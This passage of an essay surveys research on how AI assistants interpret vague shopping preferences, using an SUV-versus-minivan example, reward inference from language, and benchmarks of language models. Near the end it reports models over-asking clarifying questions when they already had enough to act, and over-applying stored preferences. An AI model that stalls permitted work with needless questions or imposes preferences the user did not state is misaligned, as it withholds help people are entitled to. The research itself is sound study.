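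| Cars offered | Already known | Chance of SUV, ceteris paribus | Totalitarian, if she takes the SUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same price and transmission | nothing | 1 | 30% |
| Expensive SUV, cheap minivan | nothing | 3/4 | 36% |
| Expensive SUV, cheap minivan | she wants a low price | 1/2 | 46% |
| Expensive manual SUV, cheap automatic minivan | she wants a low price and an automatic | 1/6 | 72% |

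The pair in the bottom row compares her least favorite SUV with her favorite minivan. If she picks the SUV, the assistant can hide the minivans, whatever she originally meant, but if she picks the minivan, they stay on the list. The assistant should therefore learn her preferences on price and transmission before it tests the remark about type. It could instead ask, "Is there any minivan you'd consider?", which is quicker, but she may say no without thinking and change her mind when she sees a price.

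Often the assistant doesn't need to ask a question. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule. The assistant considers every complete ranking that fits what the customer has said and works out which cars would be acceptable under each.

- If one car is acceptable under all the rankings, it offers that car.
- If every ranking has an acceptable car but no car is acceptable under all of them, it asks a question that would settle the matter.
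- If no car meets her requirements, for example because her budget is too low, knowing her preferences better won't help. It suggests the smallest change to the requirements that would.

A customer who wants an SUV, a low price and an automatic should get the cheap automatic SUV on either reading, so the assistant has no reason to ask about minivans while that car is in stock. If only expensive SUVs and cheap minivans are left, it needs to ask which the customer prefers.

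The rule tells the assistant to ask even when it is 99% sure of the answer and a mistake would hardly matter. It also needs a list of the preferences that are still open, which is very long for a real car. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) deals with this by modeling each user as caring about a limited set of details. Any reasonable assumption will do for the rest, so an assistant can assume something about cup holders but should ask about price. But a customer who mentions only the type of car has said nothing about either, so the assistant can't tell from her statement which one she cares about.

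### Learning values from descriptions

Reinforcement-learning researchers have built listeners of this kind. They call the speaker's value function a *reward function*, and their programs infer it by calculating which rewards would have made her likely to say what she said.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, treated the scope of a remark as one of the unknowns to be inferred. They had 99 people play guides who advised tourists on picking mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red mushroom, or describe the value of a feature, such as blue being worth −2. The guides mostly gave instructions when the tourists would visit only the patch the guide could see, and descriptions when the tourists would go on to one or three unknown patches.

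The researchers then compared programs that learned from the 2,772 remarks. A program that took each remark literally earned an average reward of 0.79 in new patches. Two programs that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred the number along with the rewards earned 0.94. This supports treating a speaker's intention as unknown, but the unknown here was how many future choices she had in mind. Each mushroom's value was the sum of its features' values, so "blue is worth −2" left no doubt about what to hold equal.

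*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) has an example closer to the SUV remark. A traveler says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. A program that learns only from which flight she wants might conclude that she likes expensive flights. But her words suggest that she cares about the airline, and Lin and colleagues point out that she may still prefer cheap flights, all else equal.

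They tested this with 2,568 remarks from 813 two-player games. One player had a secret reward function over eight flight features and described the flight she wanted, and the other had to book it. The programs then had to pick the best flight from new sets of three. A program that used only the flights the remarks pointed to was right 52.8% of the time. One that also used the wording was right 59.1% of the time, about as often as a program that knew three of the eight features perfectly and nothing about the rest.

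Wording helped most in the early rounds, because speakers tended to mention the features they cared about most. Choices became more useful later, since each one also gave information about features the speaker hadn't mentioned. An assistant can likewise learn about our customer's price preferences from which SUVs she picks.

### What happens to the features nobody mentions

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses unmentioned features most directly. Its program asks a person to choose between two options and say which features mattered. It treats the other features as irrelevant, swaps their values between the two options, and records that the person would make the same choice.

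Suppose our customer chooses an expensive automatic SUV over a cheap manual minivan and says that the type decided it. The program swaps the prices, then the transmissions, then both, turning one comparison into four. If her value function is additive, the four together require *a* > |*b*| + |*c*|, which is exactly the totalitarian condition.

Peng and colleagues knew they might infer too much. Letting the unmentioned features take any value would have meant assuming that those features never matter. They made the more cautious assumption that the features didn't matter in that comparison, so they swapped only the values the person had seen. The two approaches differ for features with many values, but with two-valued attributes and an additive value function, both lead to the totalitarian condition.

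The experiment used mushrooms with six features, such as color and smell, and three possible values for each. The 36 participants judged 30 pairs each, using scoring rules they were given rather than their own tastes. One, three or all six features counted, depending on the rule. One group of 12 only chose between mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and a third did both and described the features that mattered. The program needed the fewest examples to learn the rules when it used the third group's answers, especially when few features counted. That group didn't take significantly longer than the people who only chose, though a test with 12 people per group could easily miss a moderate difference.

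In this experiment, leaving out a feature was good evidence that it didn't matter, because participants were answering a question about what mattered and had in front of them a scoring rule that gave some features no weight. A customer who volunteers a remark about SUVs has neither the question nor the rule. Peng and colleagues also tried their method on the flight descriptions from Lin and colleagues, where speakers used their own words, and it still learned faster than from choices alone. Treating omitted features as irrelevant can therefore help on average even when speakers leave out some things they care about, but it ignores those things, which for our customer could include the price.

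### Language models and undecided pairs

Many shopping assistants now run on large language models, and nobody has to program a reading into them. None of the studies below tests the two readings directly by giving a model the SUV remark and asking about an undecided pair.

The closest study is *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, by Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026). They gave four models from 2025 a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles she prefers. In one version the items are dishes. Suppose she ranks sushi first, followed by burgers, jambalaya and tiramisu, and the bundles are sushi with tiramisu and burgers with jambalaya. The first bundle has both her favorite and least favorite dishes, so her ranking doesn't determine which bundle she prefers.

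The models almost never responded that the question had no answer. For each model and each type of ranking, at least 80% of the answers chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when the researchers compared a single high-ranked item with a bundle of over 20 others. In the version with dishes, GPT-5.2 never responded that the question had no answer in 60 attempts, and GPT-OSS-120B did so once. Both models could follow the rankings, since they answered all 60 comparisons correctly when one bundle was clearly better.

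The models also rarely described their rule as an assumption. In the main experiment, none did so in more than 17% of its answers. Letting the models write and run code didn't help, because they built the same rule into their programs.

Choosing by the best item is a lexicographic rule, and a model that applied such a rule with type first would rank every SUV above every minivan. But the researchers gave the models a full ranking of the items, which at least suggests an order of importance. The SUV remark gives no such order, so a model might interpret it more cautiously.

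### Preferences applied too widely

Other studies test whether a model sets a preference aside when it shouldn't apply. *PairPref* (2026) pairs a situation in which a stored preference should guide the answer with a similar one in which it shouldn't. When eight models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs.

One user in the benchmark drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and has just enough wristband credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 had to choose between two prepared replies, it picked the urn coffee. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. Here it acted like the assistant that hides the cheap minivan, and the benchmark counts the reply as a mistake. That verdict is debatable, because someone who drinks *only* one kind of coffee has described something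 close to a deal-breaker and may well prefer to wait.

*BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models wrongly apply preferences that don't suit the reader of a message, such as a loan officer. GPT-5.2 did so in 41% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 86%, although both were about equally good at applying preferences when they were appropriate. Greater ability may not solve the problem, since more capable base models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026).

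To find the cause, Jang and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B only whether each preference in BenchPreS applied, and it correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. When it wrote answers, those same preferences showed up strongly, with an average score of 9.44 out of 10. The researchers then scored how strongly several models favored "apply" over "suppress" when deciding. Just telling a model that it would have to write an answer afterward shifted it toward "apply", though it could still tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before. Subtracting a fixed number from this "apply" score removed much of the problem. A shopping assistant might take a simpler precaution and decide whether minivans stay on the list in a separate step, before it writes to the customer.

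Models can also apply a preference too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that they did worse when they had to extend a preference to a new situation where a similar reason held than when the original preference applied. A customer who wants an SUV for its high seats would presumably like high seats in a rental van too, and an assistant could miss that.

### Asking too little and asking too much

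According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), language models can recognize an ambiguous question if someone asks them to judge it, but otherwise they rarely mention the ambiguity or ask what the user meant.

Li and colleagues found the opposite problem when they tested their rule on newer models. They built 4,320 tasks, including choices between apartments, and told the models to choose whether to act, ask a question or propose a change to the requirements. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of the tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it already had enough information to act, as did 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors.

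The models and tasks differ between these studies, but the prompts probably explain part of the contrast. Li and colleagues listed asking among the possible responses, and a model given this option may use it too readily. Hosseini and colleagues saw this in a single experiment where models had to infer from a list of comparisons whether a person prefers one item to another. When they added "not enough information" as an option, Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from recognizing few or none of the pairs that the list left undecided to recognizing all of them. But its accuracy on the hardest pairs that did have an answer fell from 100% to 33%.

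More precise instructions can help. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6-Astra pairs of similar tasks, only one of which required a question or a change to the requirements. It got both tasks right in 76.67% of pairs with the original prompt, and in 98.33% when the prompt spelled out what each kind of response had to contain.
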